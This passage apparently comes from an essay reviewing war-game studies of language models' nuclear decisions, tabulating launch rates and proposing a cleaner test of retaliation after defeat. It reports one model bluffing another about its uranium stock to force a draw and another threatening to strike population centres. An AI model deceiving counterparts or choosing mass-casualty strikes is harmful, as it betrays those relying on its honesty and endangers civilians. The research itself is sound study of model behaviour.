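| *AI Arms and Influence* | A long game without a deadline | Level of tactical use reached in 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | A game with a deadline | Level of tactical use reached in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move in English against an enemy that cannot retaliate | A launch in 100% of runs |

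The study in the last row differs from the others in too many ways to show that the threat of retaliation restrained GPT-5.2 in those studies. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game and set the model to a low level of reasoning. A fair test of deterrence would change only the enemy's ability to strike back.

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in 54 matches of a war game in which each side can build a nuclear bomb. A nuclear launch ended 46 of them. Both sides' launches take effect at the end of the turn, and a side that launches alone wins, so the rules again reward striking.

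Only one of the 14 peace offers in those matches succeeded, and it included a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had 24 units of uranium, told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 needed for a bomb and would win unless GLM accepted a draw. GLM could not check the claim but judged it credible and accepted.

### The defender that has already lost

None of these studies reports what a model does when an attack has destroyed its country and retaliation is the only option left. Lamparth's game had no nuclear weapons, and Touchent ruled out retaliation. In Ricci's game, the loser learns of the launch only after the match is over.

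The example that Jensen and colleagues print in full comes closer. A conventional attack has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model must recommend a response. But the country is otherwise intact and still has a lot to lose. Even if another scenario described a country in ruins, the published results would not show how models answered it, because they combine all 76 escalation scenarios.

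In Payne's game, a side under all-out attack may have had one more move. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning on the fifth, possibly in the same game. But a side that could still move could also still win on territory, which gave it a reason to act that Schell's leaders in their shelters do not have.

These studies therefore do not test the central question. To test it, researchers could tell a model that its cities have been destroyed, that its submarines have survived and that nothing it does can help its own people, and then ask for its orders. They would need to leave out the score and compare the model's orders with what it had threatened before the attack.

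On the last turn of a contest over minerals in Payne's tournament, Gemini threatened to launch everything at GPT-5.2's population centres unless GPT-5.2 stopped all operations, adding that "we either win together or perish together". The threat would have been a good test of whether Gemini would carry it out, but the game ended on that turn.
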